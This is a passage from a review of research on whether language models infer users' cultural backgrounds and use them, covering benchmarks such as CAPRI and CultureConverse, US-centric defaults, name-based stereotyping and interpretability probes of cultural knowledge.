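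Two results suggest that the cue itself matters a great deal. Models also did better on American questions when the prompt stated that the user lived in the United States, even though the prompts were in English either way. The researchers also added a single local word to the prompts that didn't state the country: a dish, a currency, a city or a cultural object. The gap became much smaller for every model and language. One extra word can't have made the models better at Turkish or Bengali, so they must already have been proficient enough in those languages to answer correctly with a stronger hint.

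Some failures in the test were also reasonable. When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. A person asked for a common name "here" might also hesitate without knowing where "here" is. Stating the country does not solve everything, since it made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

### Separating language skill from cultural knowledge

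To measure the effect of language, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, added questions for which culture doesn't matter. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages on multiple-choice questions, and calculated three gaps for each model and language:

- GlobalGap, the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English, on culture-neutral questions
- LocalGap, the same difference on questions about the local culture
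- KnowledgeGap, which is LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

If a model does worse in Telugu on every kind of question, the cause is probably its weaker Telugu. Subtracting GlobalGap removes this general weakness and leaves any advantage of the local language that is specific to cultural questions.

The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so the researchers couldn't just subtract percentages. They used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The gaps are therefore differences in log-odds. The average GlobalGap was −0.79, so a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 51% chance in the local language.

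GlobalGap was not positive for any model in any language. LocalGap varied, but KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases. The averages by the amount of text and other resources available in each language are as follows:

| Languages, from fewest resources to most | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
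| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, models answered cultural questions slightly better in English than in the local language. The gap was much larger on culture-neutral questions, so the models did better on cultural questions in the local language than their general skill in it would predict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages give models better access to local knowledge, but that poor language skills hide this advantage. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest gaps on culture-neutral questions, and in most cases they answered cultural questions better in the local language.

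Part of KnowledgeGap may come from translation. The culture-neutral questions came from a benchmark that had translated them into the local languages. The cultural questions came from local sources, and the researchers used Claude to translate them into English. Any loss in translation would make models look worse in the local language on the first set and worse in English on the second, and both errors increase KnowledgeGap. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions and kept only the good ones, which limits the problem. Models may also have seen some questions during training, most likely in the original language, which would also increase KnowledgeGap.

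The study shows that models' weak language skills lower scores considerably, so they probably account for some of the gaps that Veselovsky and colleagues found, especially in Bengali. It doesn't measure how well models respond to implicit cues, because every cultural question named the country in both languages.

### Celsius or Fahrenheit

Another way to separate language skill from cues is to keep every prompt in English. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) does this with CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 conversations between a chatbot and users from ten countries. Most end with a question about a picture, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. The main test is whether the model answers in the units of the user's country. Units are usually standard within a country, unlike most cultural norms, so there is a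 correct answer to check against.

Each conversation has six versions, which range from no cultural information to an explicit statement:

| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Null | only the final question |
| Neutral | a conversation with vague phrases in place of cues |
| One cue | the conversation up to the first cue, then the question |
| Two cues | the conversation up to the second cue, then the question |
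| Full implicit | the whole conversation with both cues |
| Explicit | the neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

A French user might mention buying the thermometer at Fnac.com or give a phone number in the French format. To check that these cues work, Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in the relevant country to answer in the chatbot's place. The participants used the right units in 91% of the conversations. They did worse (75%) on the American conversations included as a control, so people don't always adapt either.

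For each conversation, the researchers asked models to name the user's country and, separately, to answer the user's question. With one cue, models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. The share of answers in the right units rose much more slowly. It was 30% to 60% without cues and, with both cues, still well below the share of correctly named countries. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama 3.2 11B, which seemed unable to connect countries with their units.

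A high score for units can be misleading because most of the ten countries use the metric system. A model that ignored every cue and always used metric units and gave prices in dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations. The models scored lower than this without cues, so they must often have chosen other units.

Miao and colleagues describe the ideal behaviour with a formula. The probability of an answer y, given the conversation X, is the sum over every possible background B:

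P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

Suppose a user named Marion Lefebvre, with postal code 44200, asks the price of a chair. From these details, a model might put the probability that she is French at 0.8 and that she is American at 0.2. If it answers in euros 95% of the time when told the user is French, and 5% of the time when told the user is American, it should answer Marion in euros with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If it does so only 40% of the time, it has the information it needs about her nationality and French currency but isn't combining it.

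Models sometimes used the wrong units even though the prompt told them to suit their answers to the user's "preference and cultural background". They chose the right units more often when they could reason before answering, and also telling them to infer the user's background first helped even more. With that instruction, the best model in each family used the right units about as often as it named the right country, or more often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost closed the gap between the two rates after a single cue, but smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a considerable gap.

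Telling the model to work out the user's background is a strong hint that the background matters. Ordinary users don't give this hint, although a developer could include it in the instructions for every conversation.

### What models assume without any cue

A model with no information about the user still has to pick a unit, and its choice reveals its cultural default. When CAPRI's conversations contained no cue, most answers gave the user's country as unknown. The most common guess was the United States, which Qwen3-VL 32B gave 94% of the time. Yet the same models mostly answered in metric units, which few Americans would use for room sizes or the weather. Metric units are the better guess for a user who could be anywhere, but a model that assumes the user is American should choose feet and Fahrenheit.

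Prices were the exception, with Gemini answering in dollars every time and the other models doing much the same. A search of a large collection of web text found 113 million occurrences of "USD", about twice as many as all the other currencies in the study combined. This frequency may explain the dollar default, but frequency explains the metric default less well, because imperial units of speed outnumbered metric ones in the same kind of search.

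The language of the conversation only partly corrects the default. In a small follow-up, the researchers translated the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL 32B could easily name the user's country from the language alone, but it still gave 29% of prices in dollars. With the language and the other cues together, the figure fell to 5%. This is the pumpkin problem again, but here the test also confirms that the model has identified the country.

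Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, found an American default on a larger scale. They asked 32 models 2,156 questions in 12 languages about laws, dates, measurements and other matters where the right answer depends on the place, without naming one. Models leaned towards answers that are correct for the United States even when the question was not in English. The bias was stronger after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, than before it. Part of the default therefore seems to come from how developers turn a model into an assistant, not only from the large share of American text in its training data.

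Evidence that models default to the country of their developer is much weaker. Miao and colleagues also asked about time expressions, such as whether a picture shows afternoon or evening, and about words for quantities, such as "few" and "some". These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers counted how often a model changed its answer when the user stated a country. Qwen3-VL 32B, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, changed its answer in 1.5% of conversations for China and 3.8% for the United States. The researchers see this as a sign that Qwen's default is closest to China. But there were only 132 conversations per country, so the answer changed twice for China and five times for the United States. It also changed twice for Israel.

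### Names and stated identities

Names are among the most common cues that a chatbot receives. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite an OpenAI analysis which found that ChatGPT's memory of its users contained their names more often than any other item. They tested 900 first names from 30 countries by adding "My name is" and the name to requests for advice about food, clothing and traditions. A second model then judged whether each response leaned towards the culture that the name came from. Responses with suggestions from several cultures didn't count. The researchers took the share of responses that leaned towards the name's culture and subtracted the share that did so when the prompt gave no name.

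Adding a name raised the average share from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Most responses therefore didn't change in this way, but the effect varied widely by name. Japanese and Korean names had some of the strongest effects, while names from Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines usually led to more generic advice.

Many names are used in several countries, and models tended to favour one or two of them. For users called Maria, 11.5% of responses leaned towards Mexico and 9.1% towards the United States, but only 0.8% towards Portugal. Pawar and colleagues also asked models directly where names came from. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, models included Canada in a list of possible countries but chose another when they could give only one. The United States is a sensible single guess for someone called James, since far more people with that name live there than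 in Canada, but it is wrong for users called James who are in Canada.

Such assumptions can do harm. In *Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues gave models names associated with different racial and gender groups and compared the meals they recommended with dietary standards. The meals recommended for names associated with Black, Hispanic or male people contained significantly more of the nutrients that people should limit. This isn't useful adaptation, since nobody benefits from getting a less healthy recommendation because of their name.

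People who state their identity openly may not get better treatment than people who only hint at it. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025), found that models made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users revealed their identity deliberately or through implicit cues. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAPRI, where models made too little use of implicit cues, because the tasks are different. A model can easily associate a name with a dish, but to choose euros for a chair it must override a strong tendency to answer in dollars.

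The choice of cue can also change a study's conclusions. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six common ways of signalling a user's identity, using seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues had broadly similar effects, but the responses varied enough to change findings about bias. Results from names alone, like those of Pawar and colleagues, may therefore not hold for users who reveal their background in other ways.

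### Cues spread over a conversation

In longer conversations, a model may know where someone is from and still have to notice that it matters. Wu and colleagues, whose test includes the meeting on King's Day, wrote 3,060 such scenarios covering 60 countries. The model learns each character's nationality at the start. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Raises the problem without help | Knows the custom when asked | Reaches its goal without conflict |
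|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 52.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 58.1% | 57.7% |

GPT-4o knew the custom more often than it raised the problem, so in at least 16% of scenarios it didn't use what it knew. The other two models raised the problem more often than they knew the custom, and GPT-4.1 did so despite knowing slightly fewer customs than GPT-4o. One explanation is that a model can be cautious without knowing the specific custom. One model, for example, avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch character because they are associated with death in China, apparently without knowing that they have a similar meaning in the Netherlands.

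When models failed to both reach their goal and avoid conflict, they nearly always reached the goal but ignored someone's expectations. This happened in 50.4% of GPT-4o's conversations and 42.0% of GPT-4.1's. They hardly ever gave up the goal to avoid offending someone.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CultureConverse*, hide more information from the model. A simulated user from one of 58 groups in East and Southeast Asia asks for practical help and reveals the circumstances over several turns. The model receives only the conversation. A judge also receives the user's identity, what a good answer should include, and a list of taboos and unsafe suggestions to avoid. In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony before a wedding and asks what the hotel should put in writing. He plans to burn incense, which may break the hotel's fire rules.

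Each of the 18 models took part in 14,610 conversations. On average, they avoided every hidden taboo and unsafe suggestion in 81.2% of them. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 91.0%, and Mistral Small the lowest, at 68.4%. GPT-5 mini had the highest score for overall quality, at 4.28 out of 5, but it also simulated the user and judged the conversations. To check its scores, the researchers had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 conversations. GPT-5 mini's scores were within one point of the people's consensus 90.1% of the time, slightly better than the agreement between individual raters. However, the assistant had received the hidden information in these conversations, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-5 mini favours its own answers over other models'.

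The judge may also be lenient. In the wedding example, the father eventually tells the assistant, "actually you missed fire safety for incense". Overlooking that conflict was one of the listed reasons to mark the assistant down, but the judge still gave the assistant full marks for helpfulness.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 mini with the user's identity, the criteria and the taboos in its instructions. The share of conversations without a violation rose by 5.5 percentage points and the overall score by 0.13. These gains are small, given that the model had been told exactly what to avoid. Either it could already work out most of what it needed from the conversation, or general politeness was enough to pass in most scenarios.

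### Does inferring a culture stereotype the user?

The studies differ on what counts as success. Pawar and colleagues count it as bias when a model suggests sushi to a user called Takashi who asks for dinner ideas, but Miao and colleagues count it as correct when the same name leads a model to give a price in yen. Both guesses may be wrong if Takashi has always lived in São Paulo.

Pawar and colleagues object that such guesses reduce people to one culture, and that people from migrant or mixed families repeatedly have to put up with them. The guesses can also look like understanding, so users may trust the advice more than they should. Better guesses wouldn't remove this problem, because even a correct guess about someone's country doesn't establish what that person eats or believes.

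One reply is that a model isn't neutral just because it refuses to guess. The models that gave every price in dollars were also assuming which currency the user needed, and they were wrong for nine of the ten countries in CAPRI. Miao and colleagues add that some adaptations are much safer than others. Nearly everyone in France pays in euros, whatever their background, while preferences about food or the role of the family vary from person to person.

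In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) propose that models should infer what an individual does rather than which group they belong to. They created 60 fictional users from six cultures and randomly chose which of their culture's values each one held. Some users therefore follow a norm, such as deferring to elders, while others from the same culture reject it. The users reveal their values in 18 conversations without saying where they are from, then ask a health question. Suggesting that the user involve elders in the decision might be good advice for someone who defers to them, but it would stereotype someone who rejects the norm.

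The researchers measured how often answers fitted the norms that a user follows and how often they fitted the user's rejection of others:

| What the model received | GPT-5.2: norms followed | GPT-5.2: norms rejected | Gemini 2.5 Pro: norms followed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: norms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations as well | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
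| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| A list of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

On rejected norms, GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% when it knew nothing about the user, and its earlier conversations with the user added only 4.4 points. Most of its success therefore came from standard advice that happened to suit people who reject the norms, although Varadarajan and colleagues describe these scores as resistance to stereotyping.

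The scores for norms that users follow show the gap between explicit and implicit cues in longer answers, with the language kept the same. GPT-5.2 scored 22.2% when the norms were stated and 6.5% when it had to infer them. Telling the model to look for cultural cues helped much less than the similar instruction in CAPRI. Choosing a unit requires one well-known fact about a country, while fitting health advice to a person requires finding the relevant remark among 18 conversations and working out what it implies.

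The absolute scores probably make the models look worse than they are. An answer to one health question has to satisfy a checklist covering many norms, and a doctor who addressed all of them in one reply would sound strange. The model that marked the answers also agreed with the two human annotators only 62% and 64% of the time, although the annotators agreed with each other only 74% of the time. The fictional users' values were combined randomly, unlike real people's, so these users may be harder to understand than real ones.

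Pawar et al. and Kantharuban et al. both argue that chatbots should tell users when an assumption about their identity has affected the answer. Users can then correct a wrong guess, which they can't do when it is hidden in a list of restaurants. For units, a model can often avoid guessing by giving both, as in "40 °C (104 °F)". CAPRI required answers with one value and one unit, so answers that gave both could not get credit.

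## Measurements inside the model

A model can correctly name a user's country and still give that user a price in the wrong currency. The answer alone can't show what happened to the information about the country. Researchers can also read and change the numbers that a model calculates between the prompt and the answer if the model is open, meaning that anyone can download its files. Some have used this access to study whether cultural errors come from missing knowledge or from knowledge that the model has but doesn't use when it writes.

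### Layers and activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, from 16 in Llama 3.2 1B to 64 in Qwen3.6 27B. Each layer calculates an adjustment to a token's list and adds it:

hᵢ(j) = hᵢ(j − 1) + gⱼ(h₁(j − 1), …, hᵢ(j − 1))

Here hᵢ(j) is the list for token i after layer j, and gⱼ is the calculation that layer j performs. These lists are the model's activations. As the formula shows, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the running total as a shared channel that the parts of the model read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

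### Probes, the logit lens and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They record the activations for many examples, each with a label such as "Finnish" or "Greek", and the classifier learns how much weight to give each activation. If it labels new examples correctly, the activations must contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also rely on something trivial, such as spelling, so its accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison.

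The logit lens shows which word the model would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. Researchers take the activations after, say, layer 20 and convert them into word probabilities as if layer 20 were the last. This shows roughly at which layer the right word becomes the most probable. However, the middle layers are not trained for this conversion, so the lens can miss information they contain, and its probabilities are unreliable.

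Activation patching is an experiment in which researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. If activations from a question about Finnish gods make the model prefer a Finnish name when the question is about Greek gods, the copied activations must affect the answer. The experiment doesn't show which calculation produced those activations. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the results depend on the choice of prompts, how much researchers replace at once and how they measure the effect.

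### Names from ten mythologies

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* used all three instruments to find out why models readily name Zeus but often fail with gods from less familiar traditions. The paper took 27 roles from a standard index of folklore and found a name for each in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. The smith of the gods, for example, is Hephaestus in Greece, Ilmarinen in Finland and Ptah in Egypt. The scoring left out four of the 270 combinations because the tradition has no figure in that role. Japanese mythology, for instance, has no survivor of a great flood.

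They then compared three measures for each of 18 open models:

- For the probe, the model read a sentence that began with the name and then gave the role. The probe had to identify the tradition from the activations for the name.
- In multiple choice, the question gave the tradition and the role, and the model chose among ten names for that role, one from each tradition.
- In free generation, the model answered the same kind of question without options. An answer counted as correct if at least three of five phrasings produced the right name.

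Random guessing would score 10% on the first two. These are the results for some of the models, using the layer where each probe did best:

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 14B | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

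The researchers sorted every combination of role and tradition into four classes, according to whether the probe identified the tradition and whether the model produced the name. The percentages are the ranges across models:

| | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | "preserved", 5% to 24% | "decoding-suppressed", 51% to 76% |
| Probe wrong | "surface luck", up to 6% | "representationally flat", 10% to 33% |

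In every model, the largest class was "decoding-suppressed", meaning cases the model recognised but named wrongly. The researchers conclude that models represent the differences between traditions well but lose them when producing the answer. On this view, better ways of getting the answer out would help more than adding training text about neglected cultures.

The two accuracies largely determine the size of that class. If the probe is right 79% of the time and the model produces the right name 26% of the time, at least 53% of cases must be recognised but wrongly named. For Gemma 4 26B, the published shares of the two classes with right names add up to at most 30%, but in the main results the model is correct 42% of the time. The class of wrongly named cases is therefore probably smaller than reported, at least for the Gemma models.

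### Larger models

In each of the five model families the researchers compared across sizes, the gap between the probe and free generation was seven or eight percentage points smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Llama's gap fell from 70 points at 1.2 billion parameters to 63 at 8 billion. The researchers estimate that a tenfold increase in size adds only about ten points to free generation, so increasing size alone would not close the gap soon.

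The accuracy gap between multiple choice and free generation shows the opposite trend, widening from the smallest to the largest model in all five families. In the Yi family, accuracy rose from 42% to 83% in multiple choice but only from 13% to 26% in free generation, so the gap nearly doubled. Some of the smallest models may have struggled with the multiple-choice format, and Llama 3.2 1B rarely answered with a letter, but the larger models still improved much more at choosing a name than at producing one.

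A model can also recognise more than its probe detects. Five of the 18 models did better in multiple choice than their probes, and Gemma 4 31B beat its probe by 26 points. A probe that learns from about 216 names at a time may miss distinctions that the model can make.

### Does the failure lie in producing the answer?

The probe has to identify "Ilmarinen" as Finnish, whereas free generation requires the model to do the reverse and produce "Ilmarinen" from "Finnish" and "smith". Many people could guess that Ilmarinen is a Finnish name without being able to name a Finnish god, and we wouldn't say that they know the answer but can't express it.

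The probe doesn't test knowledge of the roles, because the name comes first in the sentence and its activations can't reflect the words that follow. Much of the information is also in the spelling. A classifier given only the letters of each name identified the tradition 60% of the time. The activations did add information, since 17 of the 18 probes were significantly more accurate than this classifier, but the average improvement was 19 points. If a model had no information beyond spelling, and produced 26% of the names regardless of how they were spelled, about 44% of cases (0.60 × 0.74) would still count as recognised but wrongly named.

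The conclusion would have stronger support if a model retrieved the right name and then discarded it. The logit lens could reveal this if the right name appeared in the middle layers and another name later replaced it. In every model, however, the right name ranked first in fewer than 5% of cases until the last 12% of the layers. In most models, that share stayed below 25% in every layer. The lens can miss information in the middle layers, so these results don't rule out suppression, but they show no sign of it.

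The wrong answers also fit poorly with the claim that models replace figures from less familiar traditions with figures from dominant ones. If a model replaced the Finnish smith Ilmarinen with the Greek Hephaestus, it should do so across different phrasings of the same question. But when a model failed on all five phrasings, the five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. According to the paper, wrong answers tended to be refusals, hedges or other figures from the right tradition, which looks more like guessing than a strong tendency to default to Greek figures. The 1.1% probably understates how often the answers agreed, because two answers can name the same god but begin with different words, and even most correct answers didn't begin with the name.

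### What multiple choice adds

The researchers anticipated part of this objection. Because the probe chooses among ten traditions, they made the tasks comparable by having the models choose among ten names. Accuracy was still 41 points higher than in free generation, so they attribute the remaining loss to generation itself.

The multiple-choice control shows that models can use the information about traditions, which a probe can't establish. Phi-4 chose the right name as often as its probe identified the right tradition. But all ten options fill the same role, so a model can answer correctly by picking out the Finnish name, without knowing that Ilmarinen is a smith. Multiple choice therefore tests nearly the same knowledge as the probe, and the 41-point gap still includes the difference between recognising a name and recalling it.

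Some of the expected answers widen the gap further. For the role "Hell/Underworld (realm of the dead)", the dataset's Egyptian answer is Osiris. A model that answered Duat, the Egyptian name for the underworld, would get no credit, though Duat may fit the description better. In multiple choice the model would not have this problem, because Osiris would be the only Egyptian name on the list.

The researchers found their clearest evidence of a dominant default in the multiple-choice errors. For Roman questions, 49% of the errors were the Greek name for the same role, whereas evenly spread errors would give about 11%. However, at least five of the 27 Roman answers match the Greek ones: Deucalion, Prometheus, Apollo, Orpheus and Semele. If both copies appeared among the options, a model that knew these answers would pick the "Greek" copy about half the time. That would account for two or three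 of the roughly 11 errors per model, or about half of those the researchers attribute to the Greek default.

### The same question in two languages

Better evidence of unused knowledge comes from changing the language of the question. The researchers asked about each tradition in English and in a related modern language, such as Finnish for Finnish myths and Arabic for Egyptian ones. Scores were higher in English by 24 points for Greek names and 18 for Egyptian ones, but higher in the related language by 7 points for Chinese names and 6 for Finnish ones. The researchers suggest that results depend on the language in which people mostly write about each mythology. The Chinese and Finnish differences are weak evidence for this, because scores on two sets of English questions about Mesopotamia also differed by 4 points. Language models also helped to translate most of the questions, and native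 speakers had not checked all the translations.

A correct answer in either language shows that the model has learned the name. The average model produced 26% of the names in its better language and 34% in at least one of the two. About a tenth of its failures in the better language (8 of 74 percentage points) were therefore names it could produce in the other. In a check with 12 models, five questions in each language recovered more names than ten in English, so the gain did not come only from asking more often.

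The same check suggests that models could produce many other names, but not reliably. When asked in ten English phrasings, models gave the right name at least once in 45% of cases, but in six or more phrasings in only 17%. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since a model that guesses ten well-known Egyptian gods will sometimes name the right one. Still, the results fit a mixture of missing, weak and unused knowledge better than they fit a single failure at the end of the process.

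### Where a cultural cue takes effect

The mythology study also used patching, and copied activations had the most effect in the last quarter of the layers. But late activations already contain most of the answer, so copying them may just copy the answer from one prompt to the other. The results also depended on the measure used. Three Yi models showed no effect when the measure was a change in the most likely next word, but a clear effect when it was a comparison of the two names' scores.

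Veselovsky and colleagues, who measured the explicit-implicit gap, found a way to separate the two possibilities. They gave Gemma 2 9B a question in English, such as whether a common name "here" is (1) George or (2) Sergey, and copied in activations from a Russian version with the options labelled A and B. There were three informative outcomes:

- If the model still answered "1", the copied activations had not changed its choice.
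- If it answered with a letter, it had copied the answer from the Russian prompt.
- If it answered "2", it had taken over the Russian setting but applied it to the options in the English prompt.

Copying activations from early layers had little effect. From about layer 23 to layer 30 of 42, the probability of "2" rose and then fell, and copying later layers made the model output a letter. The researchers repeated the experiment by copying activations from a question with an explicit cue, such as "I live in Russia", into the same question without it. The effect appeared in the same layers and was stronger.

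This suggests that the model handles both kinds of cue similarly but gets a weaker signal from language alone. But some of the difference may come from the change of language, because the implicit test copied activations from one language to another, while the explicit test stayed within one language. The Russian question without a cue would also often have led to "George", leaving less of a Russian setting to copy.

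One of the two options was always American, so the activations may have represented something closer to "not American" than to "Russian". The experiment also covers only one model, and choosing between two names is much simpler than writing a story. Even so, it is better evidence of how a cue affects the answer than a probe would be, because the researchers changed the activations and saw the choice change. They later added steering vectors at the same layers.

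### Cultures that overlap inside the model

*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used a different method from the mythology study and reached nearly the opposite diagnosis. It introduced CultureScope, which gets a model to describe its own activations. The model first answers a question, for example by naming Zakynthos as a popular holiday spot in Greece. The researchers combine the activations for the nouns and verbs in the answer and insert them in place of the letter "x" in a second prompt, which asks for related cultural knowledge. The model then lists concepts, and a filter removes those barely related to the original question.

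The researchers use these lists to calculate a flattening score, the weighted share of one country's concepts that also appear on another country's list. They leave out concepts that appear on every country's list. Suppose the concepts for Algeria are couscous (with a weight of 0.4), Ramadan (0.3), dates (0.2) and raï music (0.1). If Ramadan and dates also appear on Iran's list, the score from Algeria to Iran is 0.5. If these two concepts make up 0.1 of the weight on Iran's much longer list, the score from Iran to Algeria is 0.1.

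In Llama 3.1 8B, the concept lists for countries in the same region tended to overlap in both directions. The lists for Iran, the United States and China contained unusually many of other countries' concepts. Yu and colleagues infer that models may represent less documented cultures, such as Ethiopia's and Algeria's, through better documented ones.

As the example shows, the scores don't establish that the model confuses cultures. A long list will contain more of another country's concepts than a short one, so the score can be lopsided even if the model has confused nothing. Some overlap is also accurate, since people in both Algeria and Iran observe Ramadan. Separating confusion from real similarity would require comparing the lists with ones written by people from each country.

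Yu and colleagues checked whether the concepts were relevant by adding them to the original questions. On everyday questions about 14 countries and regions, accuracy rose by two to six percentage points for the three models they tested. On a second dataset, where models had to find names in English versions of Arabic social media posts, accuracy fell by six points for Llama and hardly changed for the others.

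They also gave the models multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong answers. For a question about a popular family game in China, the options might include yutnori, a Korean board game. Llama chose the answer from a neighbouring country for 20% of questions and each of the other wrong answers for 18% on average. For countries whose main language has few resources, it chose the neighbour's answer slightly less often than the others (19% against 21%) and was right less often overall. The researchers conclude that models are less likely to confuse these cultures with their neighbours because they know less about them. The differences are too small to be strong evidence, but missing knowledge would explain the lower accuracy. Correcting it would take more or better training data, which the mythology study treats as a lower priority.

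The two studies' measurements can both be right, because a probe can separate ten traditions by a few distinctive features even when the model's knowledge of them overlaps a great deal. Neither the probe nor the flattening score measures how often this overlap causes mistakes when the model writes.

### Why common items displace specific ones

Activations show a model's state after training but not how training produced it. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked in the training data for the source of cultural content. They used OLMo-7B because its developers have published its training data, so they didn't need a substitute such as The Pile.

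The model wrote 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, from prompts such as "My neighbor is Vietnamese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The researchers extracted the items mentioned, such as miso soup or jeans, and searched the training data for documents that linked each item to a culture. In general, a document counted if it named that culture at least as often as all others combined and the item appeared close enough to the culture's name for the two to be read together. When one culture's share of an item's documents stood out clearly, the researchers classed the item as memorised for that culture. Biryani, for example, was classed as memorised for India, but no culture stood out for roast turkey.

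They called an item diffuse if the model produced it for at least half of the cultures without a strong link to any of them, as with chicken, rice and shirts. These two classes had very different shares of the distinct items and of the responses:

| | Food: distinct items | Food: responses | Clothing: distinct items | Clothing: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 46% | 4% | 26% | 1% |
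| Diffuse | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |

The model could therefore produce many specific dishes, but it seldom did. Li and colleagues attribute this to how often items appear in the training data. Almost all the diffuse clothing items appeared there at least 1,000 times as often as memorised ones. The more common a diffuse item was relative to the memorised ones, the more cultures the model tended to produce it for (rank correlations of 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food).

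A model can write a common word more often than a specific one that fits better. Suppose that "rice" occurs 100,000 times in the training data and "pho" 100 times, and that 1% of the mentions of rice and 60% of the mentions of pho concern Vietnam. The data would then contain 1,000 Vietnamese mentions of rice and 60 of pho. A model that reproduced these proportions would give its Vietnamese neighbour rice about 17 times as often as pho, even though it had learned that pho is Vietnamese.

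Frequency also affects whether the model learns specific items. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised dishes (a rank correlation of 0.67), and 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised clothing. In food, memorised items made up 42% of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. For poorly documented cultures, the model more often gave dishes it had memorised for other cultures. So common items can displace specific ones that the model has learned, but for some cultures it had learned few.

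The classes don't measure whether a response is right. Biryani counts as borrowed when the model names it for a Pakistani neighbour, although it is a popular dish in Pakistan. The prompt asked what the neighbour would "probably" like, and rice is a sensible guess about someone's dinner in much of the world. The researchers inferred the "memorised" label from the documents and didn't test whether the model could recall the link when asked. They also didn't retrain the model on different text, so the evidence for the frequency explanation is correlational. Instruction tuning, which OLMo-7B had not gone through, might change how often it mentions specific items.

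If the explanation is right, a model can leave out a specific item without suppressing it. A question about the name of a Vietnamese noodle soup rules out "rice" and "chicken", leaving few alternatives to "pho". In a sentence about a neighbour's dinner, every common food is an alternative.

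## Prompting, steering and training models to use what they know

If a model has learned about pho but writes "rice", a small change might be enough to make it write "pho". Fixes for cultural errors can therefore also test what a model has already learned. Naming the user's country or changing the model's activations adds no cultural facts, so if the model then reliably gets a detail right, it must have had that knowledge already. Retrieval and further training do add facts, so when they help, the model may have lacked the information or may have had it without using it.

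### Naming the culture in the prompt

Stating the country makes models choose local answers far more often, as the explicit-implicit gap shows. To find out what it does to longer texts, Veselovsky and colleagues wrote 24 prompts, including requests for a local recipe, a story about a boy and his kite, and an explanation of photosynthesis. Models answered each prompt 30 times in five languages, with and without a sentence stating where the user lives. These are the average cosine similarities between answers to the same prompt:

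| Model | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The answers became more alike for every model, although GPT-4o's increase is small enough to be due to chance. A successful remedy should reduce variety somewhat, because thirty Turkish recipes will differ less from one another than thirty recipes from around the world. The averages can't be used to distinguish this expected loss from a real fault, such as thirty stories that all take place in the same bazaar.

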